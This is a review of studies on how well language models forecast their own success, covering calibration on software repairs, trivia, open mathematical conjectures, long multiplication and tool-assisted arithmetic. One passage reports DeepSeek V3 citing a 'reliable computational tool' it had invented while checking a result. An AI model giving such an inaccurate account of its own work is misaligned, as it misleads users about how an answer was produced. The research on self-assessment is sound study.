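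A model's calibration can improve without the model getting better at finding failures. When most repairs fail, anything that makes a model more pessimistic will bring its average forecast closer to the actual success rate. To separate these effects, Kaddour and colleagues compared how far the forecasts fell on successful and on failed repairs. GPT's fell by 11 points on successes and 12 on failures, so it had become more pessimistic in general. Correcting its ordinary forecasts statistically, based on its record, lowered ECE much further, to 0.01. Claude's forecasts fell by 8 points on successes and 16 on failures, and Gemini's by 5 and 18, so the search for bugs may have helped these two find real problems. With so few tasks, neither difference is statistically significant.

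Even with the better instructions, the probabilities were too high to use without adjustment. The Brier scores were 0.31 for GPT, 0.51 for Gemini and 0.26 for Claude, while a constant forecast of 0.5 would have scored 0.25.

Asking models from several companies doesn't easily correct overconfidence either. If a forecast above 50% counts as a prediction of success, all three models predicted the same outcome on 87% of the tasks before the attempt, and only 13% of these shared predictions were right. The search for bugs reduced agreement to 44% of the tasks, and 38% of those shared predictions were right. Favouritism towards a model's own work doesn't explain the overconfidence. In a smaller test on 25 tasks, GPT rated its own patches above Gemini's, but Gemini also rated GPT's patches above its own.

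### Chatbots compared with people

People are often overconfident too. Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025) gave people and chatbots the same tasks in the five studies of *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*. They entered the prompts by hand in the chat products, using the best free versions available at the time, which are now old.

Two of the studies asked for predictions of football results and Academy Award winners. The other three asked people or chatbots to judge their own performance. After a few practice items, participants predicted how many of the coming items they would get right. They then rated their confidence in each answer and, at the end, estimated how many they had got right. The table shows the averages for 22 two-choice trivia questions that the researchers asked the chatbots in January and February 2025. AUROC is based on the confidence ratings for each answer.

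| Participant | Forecast | Estimate afterwards | Correct answers | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 11.2 | 9.7 | 11.5 | 0.50 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 17.1 | 17.2 | 13.8 | 0.57 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 14.8 | 16.5 | 9.8 | 0.62 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.1 | 15.1 | 16.2 | 0.65 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 14.8 | 13.7 | 13.2 | 0.48 |

Three of the four chatbots were better than people at distinguishing their right answers from their wrong ones. But the people got about half the questions right, as they would by guessing, and someone who guesses nearly every answer has little basis for being more confident in the right ones. Naming hand-drawn sketches is a better comparison, because people could do that task. The AUROC for it was 0.79 for people, 0.76 for ChatGPT-4 and 0.74 for Gemini 1.5 Flash.

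On the sketches, Gemini predicted that it would recognise 10 of the 20, recognised 0.9 on average, and afterwards estimated that it had recognised 14.4. ChatGPT-4 also became more overconfident after the task, while people's estimates became more accurate. *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, a Carnegie Mellon University news article by Bittel, reports that only the humans appeared able to adjust their expectations afterwards. This is true of the sketches, but on the trivia questions both Claude models' estimates improved after the task and people's did not.

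Another set of 30 two-choice questions, whose answers were not online, concerned an unnamed university. Participants who recognised how little they could know should have forecast a score not far above the 15 expected from guessing. People forecast 18.0 and got 15.5 right. ChatGPT-4o was further off, forecasting 22.7 and getting 16.3 right. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet forecast their scores more accurately than people did, missing by about one question and less than half a question respectively.

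People tend to be underconfident on easy tasks and overconfident on hard ones. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (Xu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) found that the confidence of Llama 3 70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o responded less to difficulty than people's does. When Barkan and colleagues told models the result of each attempt, some became less overconfident, but all remained overconfident to some extent.

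### Asking about effort or ability

It may be better to ask models about something other than their confidence. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) had twelve models answer questions from 38 tasks, including coding, mathematics, science and translation, and then rate themselves from 1 to 10. As well as confidence, the models rated six things that psychologists use to describe how people assess a situation. Three concern competence (effort, ability and understanding) and three concern feelings and aims (pleasantness, self-esteem and relevance to one's goals). The researchers treat the ratings only as signals and do not claim that models feel anything.

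The models included GPT-5.2 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2. For most of them, ratings of effort or ability predicted failure better than confidence did, with higher effort indicating likely failure. On the harder tasks, the best rating for each model had an average AUROC 6.7 points above confidence for the closed models and 8.9 points above it for the open ones, on a 100-point scale. These averages somewhat overstate the advantage over confidence, because choosing the best of several ratings after seeing the results favours those that did well by chance. However, effort came out ahead so often that chance is unlikely to explain the whole advantage. The ratings for feelings and aims were of little use.

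Effort predicted failure best on tasks that need several steps of reasoning, while ability and confidence were better predictors on tasks that involve recalling facts. This makes sense, since a model can retrieve a wrong fact as easily as a right one. Overall, failures were also easier to predict on factual tasks than on reasoning tasks.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues also report that effort is better calibrated than confidence. This result is harder to interpret because it depends on how one converts effort ratings into probabilities, and a rating of 3 out of 10 is not a 70% chance of success. The finding that effort ranks answers better does not depend on this conversion.

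The models gave all these ratings after answering, so a model cannot use them to decide whether to call a tool before it tries a question. In a smaller test, the researchers asked six models to reflect before answering and let them decline. Claude was best at choosing which questions to decline when it considered effort. It scored 0.59 after considering effort, 0.49 after considering confidence and 0.32 with no instruction to reflect, on a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the share of its failures a model avoids with the share of its refusals that are justified. The wording made almost no difference for GPT-5.2 mini. Llama 3.3 70B did worse when it considered effort than with no instruction, and Gemini scored below 0.1 under every wording, though its ratings contained useful information. An extra question about effort is worth testing, particularly for reasoning tasks, but it does not work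 for every model.

### Which differences between models hold up

Some models answer yes more readily than others whatever the task. Moran and Whiting asked 20 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, for yes-or-no forecasts on six benchmarks. They compared how often each model answered yes under five versions of the question, drawn from a mathematics benchmark and a general-knowledge one. These rates typically had a correlation of about 0.5 between versions. The Gemini family was consistently the most overconfident, which agrees with Gemini 3 Pro's forecasts of 99% on software repairs. The tendency has exceptions, such as Gemini 2.0 Flash's good estimate on the university questions.

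The amount of overconfidence is much less stable. If a model's forecasts vary less across tasks than its success rate, it will look overconfident on hard tasks and may look underconfident on easy ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet underestimated its score on trivia, where it got 73% right, while the Sonnet models overestimated their success at repairing software. Comparing two models' overconfidence is therefore informative only if both attempted the same tasks.

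*The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (Cacioli, 2026) is the widest comparison of how well models tell right answers from wrong ones. In March and April 2026, Cacioli gave 33 models up to 1,500 MMLU questions each and asked for an answer followed by a confidence rating from 0 to 100. The ratings therefore measure confidence after answering.

| Family | Models | Mean AUROC | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|---|
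| Anthropic Claude | 8 | 0.777 | 0.708–0.806 |
| DeepSeek | 3 | 0.740 | 0.716–0.769 |
| Zhipu GLM | 1 | 0.697 | – |
| OpenAI | 5 | 0.695 | 0.582–0.800 |
| Google Gemini | 7 | 0.693 | 0.623–0.765 |
| Qwen | 4 | 0.669 | 0.621–0.745 |
| Google Gemma | 5 | 0.573 | 0.498–0.771 |

A model's overall score is repeatable on this test. When Cacioli randomly split the questions into two halves, the models' scores on the two halves had a correlation of 0.87. The ranking of model families is less likely to carry over to other tasks. Claude ranks first here, but most Claude models were worse than several GPT and Llama models at forecasting success on Python problems. Scores also vary within a family. GPT-5.4 scored 0.649, well below the 0.793 scored by GPT-oss-20B, OpenAI's much smaller open model.

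Cacioli's results partly reproduce the improvement that Barkan and colleagues found among Claude models. Claude Opus's AUROC rose from 0.708 in version 4.1 to 0.798 in version 4.5, then stayed at about that level in versions 4.6 and 4.7. AUROC can rise because a model gives lower confidence to its errors or because it stops making its most confident errors. To distinguish these, Cacioli looked at the questions that Opus 4.1 had answered wrongly with a confidence of at least 70. Opus 4.5 corrected 35% of them, and its confidence in the answers that were still wrong was about 8 points lower. Cacioli reads this as better self-monitoring. But confidence fell by about as much on the questions that Opus 4.5 now got right, so the newer model may simply be less confident on hard questions. Google's Gemma improved by making fewer confident errors. Gemma 4 31B corrected 83% of those made by Gemma 3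 27B and remained almost as confident in the answers that were still wrong.

The way researchers ask about confidence can change which models look good. For 20 of the models, Cacioli also had results from a test that asked them after each answer whether to keep or withdraw it. Their scores on the two tests were uncorrelated. DeepSeek-R1 withdrew 95% of its correct answers, yet its confidence ratings on MMLU had an AUROC of 0.769. The two tests also used different questions, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of wording. Xu and colleagues give cleaner evidence. When they asked models to answer as an expert or a layman, or as a person of a particular race, gender or age, the models' stated confidence followed stereotypes while their accuracy stayed the same. *Agentic Large Language Models* adds that confidence stated in words and confidence calculated from a model's word probabilities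 measure different things.

Even an accurate forecast may reflect little that is specific to the model making it. Suppose Claude predicts that it can answer a question and Gemini predicts that it cannot. If each forecast reflects the model's own strengths, Claude should do better than Gemini on such questions. Moran and Whiting compared every pair of models this way and found almost no such relationship once they allowed for one model being better overall. A Claude model's forecasts predicted a Gemini model's results about as well as its own. On factual questions, the models' forecasts largely agreed on which questions were difficult but differed in how difficult a question had to be before a model predicted that it could not answer.

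This extends Blandfort and Pawar's result from whole subjects to single questions. It does not rule out a small individual signal, because yes-or-no answers don't distinguish a forecast of 60% from one of 95%. Kadavath and colleagues did find a difference of about six points after training models to forecast. But training may not teach a model to recognise all its errors. In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition when trained to predict their own accuracy*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) found that only one part of the skill carried over to new sets of questions, the part that tracks how consistent a model's answers are.

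The newest models in these comparisons are Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Their developers have since released stronger models. Forecasting ability changed unevenly across earlier generations, so there is no good reason to assume that these later models forecast better or worse.

Differences between subjects are more dependable than individual models' strengths in particular subjects. Cacioli sorted the MMLU questions into six groups. Over all 33 models, confidence was most informative on applied and professional subjects such as law, medicine and accounting, with a mean AUROC of 0.750. It was least informative on natural science, at 0.662, and formal reasoning, which includes mathematics, at 0.655. Applied subjects ranked first in all 500 reshuffled samples of the questions. A single model's pattern across the six groups was much less stable, with a typical correlation of 0.16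 between halves of the test. Many models made only about 20 errors in a group, too few to measure such a pattern well. A user can expect confidence ratings on mathematics questions like these to be less reliable than ratings on law questions, but can't use the results to pick the model whose ratings are best for mathematics.

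## Mathematics: forecast skill against measured skill

Mathematics is well suited to testing whether a model knows its limits. A computer can check every digit of a product and, for some problems, every line of a proof, so there is little argument about whether the model succeeded. A leading model greatly overestimated how many open research problems it could solve, but models seem to have underestimated their skill at long multiplication. Many of the other results people cite on this subject are only scores, with no predictions from the models to compare them with.

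### Knowing a method and carrying it out

A model can explain long multiplication correctly and still get a long multiplication wrong. The schoolbook method for two 20-digit numbers multiplies each digit of the first by each digit of the second, which takes 20 × 20 = 400 small products, and then adds the results. If each small product is right with probability q, independently of the others, then all 400 are right with probability q⁴⁰⁰. This ignores mistakes in the adding.

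| Chance that each step is right | Chance that all 400 are right |
|---|---|
| 99% | 2% |
| 99.9% | 67% |
| 99.99% | 96% |
| 99.9975% | 99% |

This makes success hard to forecast as well as to achieve. A model that estimates its steps to be 99.9% reliable when the true figure is 99% will forecast a 67% chance of success and succeed 2% of the time, although its estimate for a single step was off by less than one percentage point. Familiarity with the method doesn't help here, since it is the same in both cases.

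Treating errors as independent is a simplification. If errors cluster in certain multiplications, such as those with many carries, more of the others are entirely correct. A model can also check its work and correct mistakes. Both effects make long multiplication more feasible than the table suggests.

Even for a model without tools, the correct answer to "Can you multiply two 20-digit numbers?" also depends on whether the model may write out its working. Writing it out lets the model take the steps one at a time, whereas a model that must reply with only the answer has to begin with the leading digit, which can depend on carries from every column to the right.

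### Limits without tools

In January 2026, Sato (2026), in *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five*, measured how far OpenAI's GPT-5.2 gets before its first mistake. The *zero-error horizon* is the largest size up to which a model solves every problem of a given kind. If Tₙ is the set of all problems of size n or smaller, and C is the set of problems the model answers correctly under one fixed prompt, then

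horizon = max{n : Tₙ ⊆ C}.

For multiplication, the size is the larger of the two factors. Sato called GPT-5.2 through the API without tools and, for multiplication, told it to answer with only the integer.

| Task | Horizon | First failure | Right answer | GPT-5.2's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplying two numbers | 126 | 127 × 82 | 10,414 | 10,314 |
| Is the number of 1s in a string odd or even? | 4 characters | 11000 | Even | Odd |
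| Do the brackets in a string balance? | 10 characters | A string of 11 brackets | No | Yes |
| Fewest colours so that no two linked points match | 4 points | 5 points with 4 links | 2 | 3 |

The bracket failure is the most surprising, because a string with an odd number of brackets can never balance. Reasoning did not reliably help, since on 22 January 2026 the version of GPT-5.2 in ChatGPT that reasons before answering also often got such a string wrong.

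To reach a horizon of 126, GPT-5.2 had to get all 15,876 products of numbers up to 126 right. The measure is deliberately strict, so a model can have a short horizon and still be highly accurate. Sato also tested Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. The versions with 32 billion and 72 billion parameters each got 98.6% of the products up to 99 × 99 right, but their horizons were 33 and 42.

Sato suggests using the horizon as a warning line. Someone using GPT-5.2 without tools could trust it with two-digit multiplication and be more careful with three-digit numbers. Such a rule serves as a forecast, but it is based on tests of the model rather than the model's self-assessment. The horizon has to be measured again for each model, and it depends on the prompt. Across five wordings of the question, the horizon of the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 ranged from 26 to 43. The horizon also doesn't give the chance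 of success beyond it, since a model can make one error among the products that involve 127 and still have a high success rate at that size.

The Qwen2.5 results also show that a model can have a method and still make mistakes. The smallest version, with half a billion parameters, was most accurate on products that appear often in web text, which suggests that it had memorised them. It got 55% of the products up to 99 × 99 right but answered 2 for 1 × 1. The correlation between a product's frequency in web text and the model's accuracy fell from 0.27 in this version to 0.04 in the largest. The larger models' errors looked more like those of a person doing long multiplication. For example, the 32-billion-parameter model answered 1,006 for 34 × 29 instead of 986. In the largest model, 90% of the wrong answers were off by a multiple of ten, up to 100, so the last digit was right. Carries also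 affected the larger models more than the smaller ones.

Small models still make many such errors. In October 2026, *Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day) tested five small open models on 16,991 multiplications, ranging from one digit by one digit to three digits by four. The models had to fill in the answer without writing out any steps.

| Model | Right answers |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 60.8% |
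| Qwen3.5-2B | 56.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 50.4% |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 28.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 25.0% |

These totals depend on the mix of problems, nearly half of which were two-digit by two-digit. Gemma got 40% of those right, but only 2.6% of the three-digit by three-digit problems and 0.8% of the three-digit by four-digit ones. The model with special training in mathematics did worse than two general models of about the same size.

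Qwen3.5-2B's wrong answers were often close, off by 1.1% on average. In the tens column, 92.7% of its wrong digits had the same parity (odd or even) as the right digit, compared with about 44% by chance. This pattern was weaker in the other two Qwen models and absent in Gemma and Llama. In the highest columns, most of Qwen3.5-2B's wrong digits were off by one. Bolton and colleagues take this as a sign that the model tracks a number's rough size and the parity of its digits more reliably than the digits themselves.

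Such errors would be hard for a model to notice. A rough estimate of the product will not reveal that an answer is 1% out, and checking the last digit will not reveal an error of exactly 20. If a model's confidence depends on whether an answer looks about right, the model will be nearly as confident in these errors as in its correct answers. Bolton and colleagues did not test this, because they did not ask for confidence.

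The small models' scores are also weak evidence about the models companies now sell through their APIs. *LLM Mental Math* (2025), an informal check on a personal website, gives models seven multiplications five times each. The easiest is 12 × 12, and the hardest multiplies two nine-digit numbers, which takes 81 digit products by the schoolbook method. In a June 2026 update, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 got all 35 attempts right. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 32, GPT-5.4 Mini and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview got 30 each, and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite got 10.

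No model solved the nine-digit problem in the first round, in May 2025. Comparisons with that round are unreliable because it checked answers against a value that the software had rounded, so it may have marked correct answers as wrong. The older models did not get a second try. Five correct answers out of five is also a small sample. A model that solves such problems only 55% of the time would get all five right about one time in twenty.

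Even so, a limit measured in one year can be badly out of date the next, which can also mislead models about their own abilities. Variengien suggests that a model's idea of its abilities comes from its training text, which may well include statements that language models cannot multiply large numbers. A new model that repeats these statements will underrate itself. *LLM Mental Math* also records the opposite mistake. While checking a result, DeepSeek V3 referred to a "reliable computational tool" that it had made up.

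### Everyday calculations

People sometimes take low scores on ordinary calculations as proof that models overrate their mathematical ability. *The ORCA Benchmark* (Herambourg, Siuda and colleagues, 2025), published in November 2025, tested five models that October on 500 questions of the kind people put to online calculators, on topics such as savings, body mass index and electrical circuits.

| Model | All questions | Mathematics and conversions | Physics |
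|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.0% | 83.0% | 43.0% |
| Grok 4 | 62.8% | 76.9% | 43.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 52.0% | 74.1% | 31.3% |
| ChatGPT-5 (free version) | 49.4% | 66.7% | 34.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 45.2% | 59.9% | 26.6% |

Four of the paper's seven authors work for Omni Calculator, a company that publishes online calculators. The company's calculators also supplied the correct answers used for marking. Omni has a commercial interest in the finding that chatbots calculate badly, and the paper recommends that language models leave exact computation to dedicated software. This is a reason to check the marking closely, though it does not make the results wrong.

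An answer counted as correct only if it matched Omni's displayed figure after rounding. When a model gave fewer decimals, the researchers asked it once for more. Gemini lost a point for giving a body mass index of 31.8 instead of 31.9. Rounding and precision errors made up 34.7% of all errors, and calculation mistakes 33.4%. Forgiving the rounding and precision errors would raise the five models' average accuracy from 54% to about 70%. Some of these errors matter more than others. On a question about a $50,000 deposit, DeepSeek's answer was $1.82 too low.

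Some of the supposed errors come from assumptions that the question left open. One question asked how much a 35-year-old with $40,000 who saves $500 a month will have at 67 if the return is 7%, compounded annually. Omni's answer is $1,009,919.76 and Grok 4's is $1,056,211.38. Herambourg and colleagues attribute the difference to a slip of about $48 in one step, but this cannot explain a gap of more than $46,000. The question does not specify when in the year the savings are paid in. Grok's answer is exactly what one gets if each year's $6,000 is paid in at the start of the year, while Omni's calculation uses the end.

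Another question gave four properties of a composite material and asked for its stress concentration factor. ChatGPT-5 responded that the information was insufficient, and the researchers counted this as a refusal. But that factor normally depends on the shape of the hole or notch where the stress builds up, and the question mentioned neither. ChatGPT-5 lost a point for what was arguably a correct assessment that it could not give an answer.

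The benchmark is also an imperfect measure of unaided skill. The researchers used the companies' chat and testing pages instead of the API, so they did not control which instructions and tools the models had.

Low accuracy alone does not show that a model overestimates its skill. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 45% of the questions right. It would not have been overconfident if it had forecast 45%, whereas a model that forecast 100% and got 97% would have been slightly overconfident. ORCA and the studies of multiplication by Sato and by Bolton and colleagues measured models' skill but did not ask them for a forecast to compare it with.

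### Conjectures that a model chose for itself

*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, November 2026) makes the full comparison between forecast and measured skill on very hard mathematics. The researchers tested GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, an OpenAI model, in geometric analysis, which uses differential equations to study curved shapes. On 12 August 2026 the model listed 100 open conjectures that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of proving or disproving in one or two focused sessions, and gave each a probability of success between 0.50 and 0.99. The researchers asked for 50 little-known and 50 moderately well-known conjectures so that the model would not choose only obscure, easy problems.

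The same model family then worked on all 100 until 1 September. It could search the web and the research literature, run symbolic and numerical calculations, keep files, and use several copies of itself in parallel as researchers and reviewers. A separate copy had to check each claimed solution. The solutions were also written in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step of a proof, and further checks compared each Lean statement with the original conjecture.

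Khaitan and colleagues excluded thirteen conjectures from the main analysis. Eight had already been solved when the model gave its forecasts, two of them by the model itself while it was making the list. Three more did not state a clear true-or-false question. In the remaining two, the model had answered the question as written but not the one the mathematicians meant. One of these involved an equation with a parameter a, and the written question did not exclude the case where a is zero. In that case the equation imposes no condition, so a counterexample is easy to find.

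The model's average forecast on the 87 valid conjectures was 0.617, which implies that it would solve about 54 of them. It solved nine, or 10.3%.

| Forecast | Conjectures | Average forecast | Solved | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50–0.59 | 42 | 0.525 | 2 | 4.8% |
| 0.60–0.69 | 19 | 0.621 | 1 | 5.3% |
| 0.70–0.79 | 17 | 0.724 | 3 | 17.6% |
| 0.80–0.89 | 8 | 0.825 | 3 | 37.5% |
| 0.90–0.99 | 1 | 0.900 | 0 | 0% |

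The forecasts were too high in every band. Overconfidence and ECE were both 0.513. The Brier score was 0.351, compared with 0.25 for a constant forecast of 0.5 and about 0.09 for a constant forecast equal to the actual success rate. Including the two conjectures that the model solved while making its list would raise its success rate only to 12% (11 of 89), so the forecasts would still be much too high.

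The nine solutions are somewhat uncertain. Lean's library does not yet contain all the geometry these problems need, so the proofs of several harder results assume some geometric facts. If one of these solutions later fails, the overconfidence will turn out to be greater.

The model often gave high forecasts because it saw a promising way to reduce a conjecture to a simpler problem, which it then could not solve. It gave 90% to a conjecture about minimal surfaces, which it reduced to a set of inequalities that it could not prove. It gave 85% to another, which it reduced to the signs of two explicit quantities, but it did not establish those signs. As in long multiplication, having a plausible method was not enough. But a schoolbook method is certain to work if every step is right, while a promising approach to an open conjecture may not work at all.

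#### How the selection affects the result

The conjectures were selected using the model's own estimates, which makes the gap larger than it would be on a general collection of problems. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that the model has a 5% chance of solving each of 900 hard conjectures and a 60% chance of solving each of 100 easier ones. It mistakes 45 hard ones for easier ones and 45 easier ones for hard ones, so it forecasts a 60% chance for 100 conjectures and a 5% chance for the other 900.

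Over the whole collection, the model's average forecast and its expected success rate are both 10.5%, so it is not overconfident overall. Suppose it is then asked to choose the conjectures it has at least a 50% chance of solving. It picks the 100 with a forecast of 60%, but only 55 of these are really easier, so it can expect to solve 55 × 0.6 + 45 × 0.05, or about 35. It is overconfident by 25 percentage points on the problems it chose, because choosing by forecast includes its overestimates and excludes its underestimates.

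If the model were well calibrated at every level of forecast, it would solve 60% of the problems it rated at 60%, however they were chosen, so selection could not produce such a gap. The study therefore shows that this model's forecasts of 50% and above were much too high. It doesn't show how overconfident the model would be on conjectures that someone else picked, because Khaitan and colleagues have no forecasts below 50%. The figure for self-chosen problems is the relevant one for a mathematician who asks a model which open problems it could solve.

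#### Whether the ranking is useful

The forecasts worked better as a ranking of the conjectures, with an AUROC of 0.714. The model solved four of the 17 conjectures with a forecast of at least 0.75 (23.5%) and five of the other 70 (7.1%).

This result is less certain than the overconfidence because it depends on only nine solved conjectures, some of them related. Two shared one line of argument and three shared another. When Khaitan and colleagues allowed for groups of related problems, the 95% interval for AUROC ran from 0.41 to 0.91, which includes 0.5, the value expected from guessing. They calculated this interval on 92 conjectures, before removing the unclear ones. Eight of the nine solved conjectures were also little known. The ninth was moderately well known and had a forecast of 0.50, the lowest possible.

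Another problem is that the researchers did not record how much work went into each conjecture. If the model worked longer on those it thought promising, its forecasts would have helped cause the successes it predicted. By contrast, restricting the list to forecasts of 50% and above probably made the ranking look worse, because it removed the problems the model thought hopeless.

The model had search and computation tools throughout, so it did not fail for lack of a calculator. Khaitan and colleagues note that mathematicians also misjudge which problems they can solve, sometimes for years. They didn't ask mathematicians for forecasts on these conjectures, so their study does not show whether the model's forecasts were worse than an expert's.

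### Low forecasts on long multiplication

Some informal experiments on long multiplication suggest the opposite. An independent experimenter on a web forum gave Claude Opus 4.5 twelve problems, ranging from multiplying two 3-digit numbers to multiplying two 14-digit numbers, and asked how confident it was that it could solve each by hand. It put its chances on the first four at 92%, 75%, 40% and 15%, and solved all four. It put its chances on each of the other eight at 3% or less, and gave up on them.

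The experimenter then changed the instructions, telling the model that another copy had solved all twelve problems and that it must attempt every one, use two methods and make sure the results agreed. It reportedly solved all twelve in each of four runs, while still giving itself less than a 1% chance on the last six.

It is uncertain whether the models worked without tools. The experimenter asked them not to use code, but used chat products and Google's AI Studio instead of bare API calls, and so could not control what the surrounding software provided. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 answered some of the largest problems immediately and could not show how they had reached their answers, so the experimenter could not rule out hidden code. Claude wrote out its steps, which is better evidence that it did the work itself but does not prove that no code ran.

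Solving the twelve problems once by the schoolbook method takes 1,010 digit products, so four runs take 4,040. If each product were right 99.9% of the time, the chance of getting all of them right would be about 2%. For the claim to hold, Claude's steps must have been more reliable than that, or its second method caught the errors, or it had help from code. The first two are possible. Claude Opus 4.8, a later model, solved the nine-digit problem in *LLM Mental Math* five times out of five.

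The low forecasts were also less mistaken than they look. Under the original instructions, Claude gave itself a 3% chance of solving the seven-digit problem and then gave up on it. The forecast was a good prediction of what it would do under those instructions, but a poor one of what it could do when made to persevere and check its work. A forecast of success only has a definite meaning if the amount of effort is fixed, and in this experiment the instructions changed the effort. The study of open conjectures has the same problem, because the model forecast success in one or two sessions but the work was not held to a fixed amount of effort.

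Claude's stated probabilities were also unstable. For nine-digit multiplication, it gave 0.1% when asked only for its confidence, but 15% to 25% when it knew it would have to solve the problem next. It gave 15% on ten 15-digit problems, which it also reportedly solved, though it had given less than 1% on smaller ones.

These tests come from one person, who did four runs per condition and discarded one of them as an outlier before averaging. They can support the claim that a model sometimes predicts it has almost no chance of getting a multiplication right and then gets it right, but they can't show how often this happens, how large the error usually is, or whether it occurs through an API without tools. A controlled repetition would be easy to run, because a program can generate new multiplications of any size and check the answers.

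A model can underestimate itself on multiplication and overestimate itself on open conjectures. It solves nearly all the multiplication problems, so its forecasts there have little room to be too high, and it solves almost none of the conjectures, so its forecasts there have little room to be too low. The underestimates may also arise because training text describes language models as bad at arithmetic, and the overestimates because an attractive idea for a proof can make the proof seem easier to finish than it is. Neither explanation has been tested directly.

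### Comparing models on the same mathematics

Finding out which models best forecast their own results in mathematics requires several models to make forecasts on the same problems before attempting them. There is little evidence of this kind. Barkan and colleagues compared three families of models, but on programming tasks. Moran and Whiting included mathematics among their benchmarks for 20 models, but asked for a yes or no instead of a probability. Khaitan and colleagues tested only one model.

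Kale did collect percentages from two API models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The 500 mathematics problems came from questions on Mathematics Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site. The table compares these problems with 400 logic puzzles and shows each measure before and after the model answered.

| Model and subject | AUROC before, after | ECE before, after | Brier before, after |
|---|---|---|---|
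| GPT-5.4, mathematics | 0.72, 0.75 | 0.38, 0.32 | 0.37, 0.33 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, mathematics | 0.50, 0.79 | 0.19, 0.11 | 0.23, 0.14 |
| GPT-5.4, logic | 0.68, 0.69 | 0.48, 0.29 | 0.47, 0.31 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, logic | 0.77, 0.70 | 0.34, 0.47 | 0.32, 0.46 |

Before answering, Claude could not tell which mathematics problems it would get right. Its AUROC was 0.5, the level of guessing, with a 95% interval from about 0.41 to 0.59. After answering, it could tell fairly well which ones it had got right. GPT-5.4 ranked the problems better than Claude did in advance, but its ranking improved little after it answered them. At both stages, GPT-5.4's probabilities were further from its success rates than Claude's were from its own.

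The logic puzzles partly reversed this pattern. Claude ranked those problems in advance better than GPT-5.4 did, and answering them made its confidence less accurate. Even within this one experiment, neither model was consistently better at knowing its limits. The language of the question mattered much less. When Kale translated the mathematics problems into Marathi, an Indian language, the ECE of the advance forecasts rose by 0.03 for GPT-5.4 and by less than 0.01 for Claude.

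These numbers do not show whether the models overestimated their mathematical skill, because ECE ignores the direction of the error. Kale also limited every reply to 450 tokens, which is short for a mathematics problem with written working, so some answers may have failed because the model ran out of space. The forecast prompt did not mention the limit, so the models may have been forecasting their success at an easier task than the one they had to do.

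It is still fairly clear that asking Claude Sonnet 4.6 in advance which of these mathematics problems it will fail is no better than picking them at random. Asking how sure it is after it answers would identify many of the failures, but it would have to attempt every problem. For GPT-5.4, asking beforehand works nearly as well as asking afterwards, without requiring any attempts.

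## The same problems with and without tools

A model that makes mistakes in long multiplication can still get the product right by writing one line of code. The computer does the calculation, but the model has to specify the right calculation and use the result. Researchers can measure how well a model does this by giving it the same problems with and without the tool.

### The steps of a tool call

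Suppose a user asks what 4,317 items cost at £26.85 each, less a 15% discount. The model first has to recognise that the question contains a calculation it should hand over. It then chooses a tool and writes a request in the form the tool accepts, such as `4317 * 26.85 * 0.85`. A model only produces text, so the harness has to find the request, run it and add the result, 98524.7325, to the conversation. The model reads the result and answers £98,524.73.

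| Step | What can go wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise the calculation | The model makes no call | It works out the price unaided and gets a digit wrong |
| Choose a tool and write the request | The request is malformed | `4317 * 26.85 *` |
| | The tool is the wrong one | A web search for the price |
| | The logic is wrong | Multiplying by 0.15, which gives the discount instead of the price |
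| Run the request | The tool returns a wrong result | 98254.7325 |
| Use the result | The model miscopies or misreads it | £9,852.47 |

Some of these failures produce an error message and others are silent. *Tools Fail* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2024) treats this distinction as central. If a calculator rejects `15 x 58` because it needs `15 * 58`, the model can correct its request. Multiplying by 0.15 when the problem calls for a different calculation produces no message, because the expression is valid and the calculator evaluates it correctly.

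Tools help with long calculations mainly because they leave the model with fewer steps to get right. If each step is 99% reliable and errors are independent, a model has a 2% chance of computing the 400 single-digit products needed to multiply two 20-digit numbers without an error, but a 96% chance of completing the four steps of a tool call correctly. Length still matters somewhat, because the model has to copy every digit into the request and every digit of the result into its answer.

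### Adding long numbers

In *AI-rithmetic* (February 2026), Bie, Dick and colleagues at Google measured this effect on addition. They generated 100 random sums for each length from 1 to 100 digits and asked each model to write just the answer. They tested Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemma 3 27B without tools, and Gemini 2.5 Pro again with code execution. As the numbers grew, every model without tools became much less accurate, while Gemini 2.5 Pro with code execution kept its accuracy. Most of the models without tools already made a noticeable number of errors at 20 digits.

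Most of the unaided errors were of two kinds. In a misalignment, the model adds the numbers as if one of them were shifted sideways, so that 555,555 + 123,456 becomes 5,555,550 + 123,456. In a *close carry* error, the model fails to carry from a column that adds up to exactly 10, or carries from one that adds up to 9. For example, the tens column of 345 + 256 adds up to 10, including the 1 carried from the units, and a model that fails to carry from it answers 501 instead of 601. Together, the two kinds account for 92% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors, 88% of Claude Opus 4.1's and 63% of GPT-5's.

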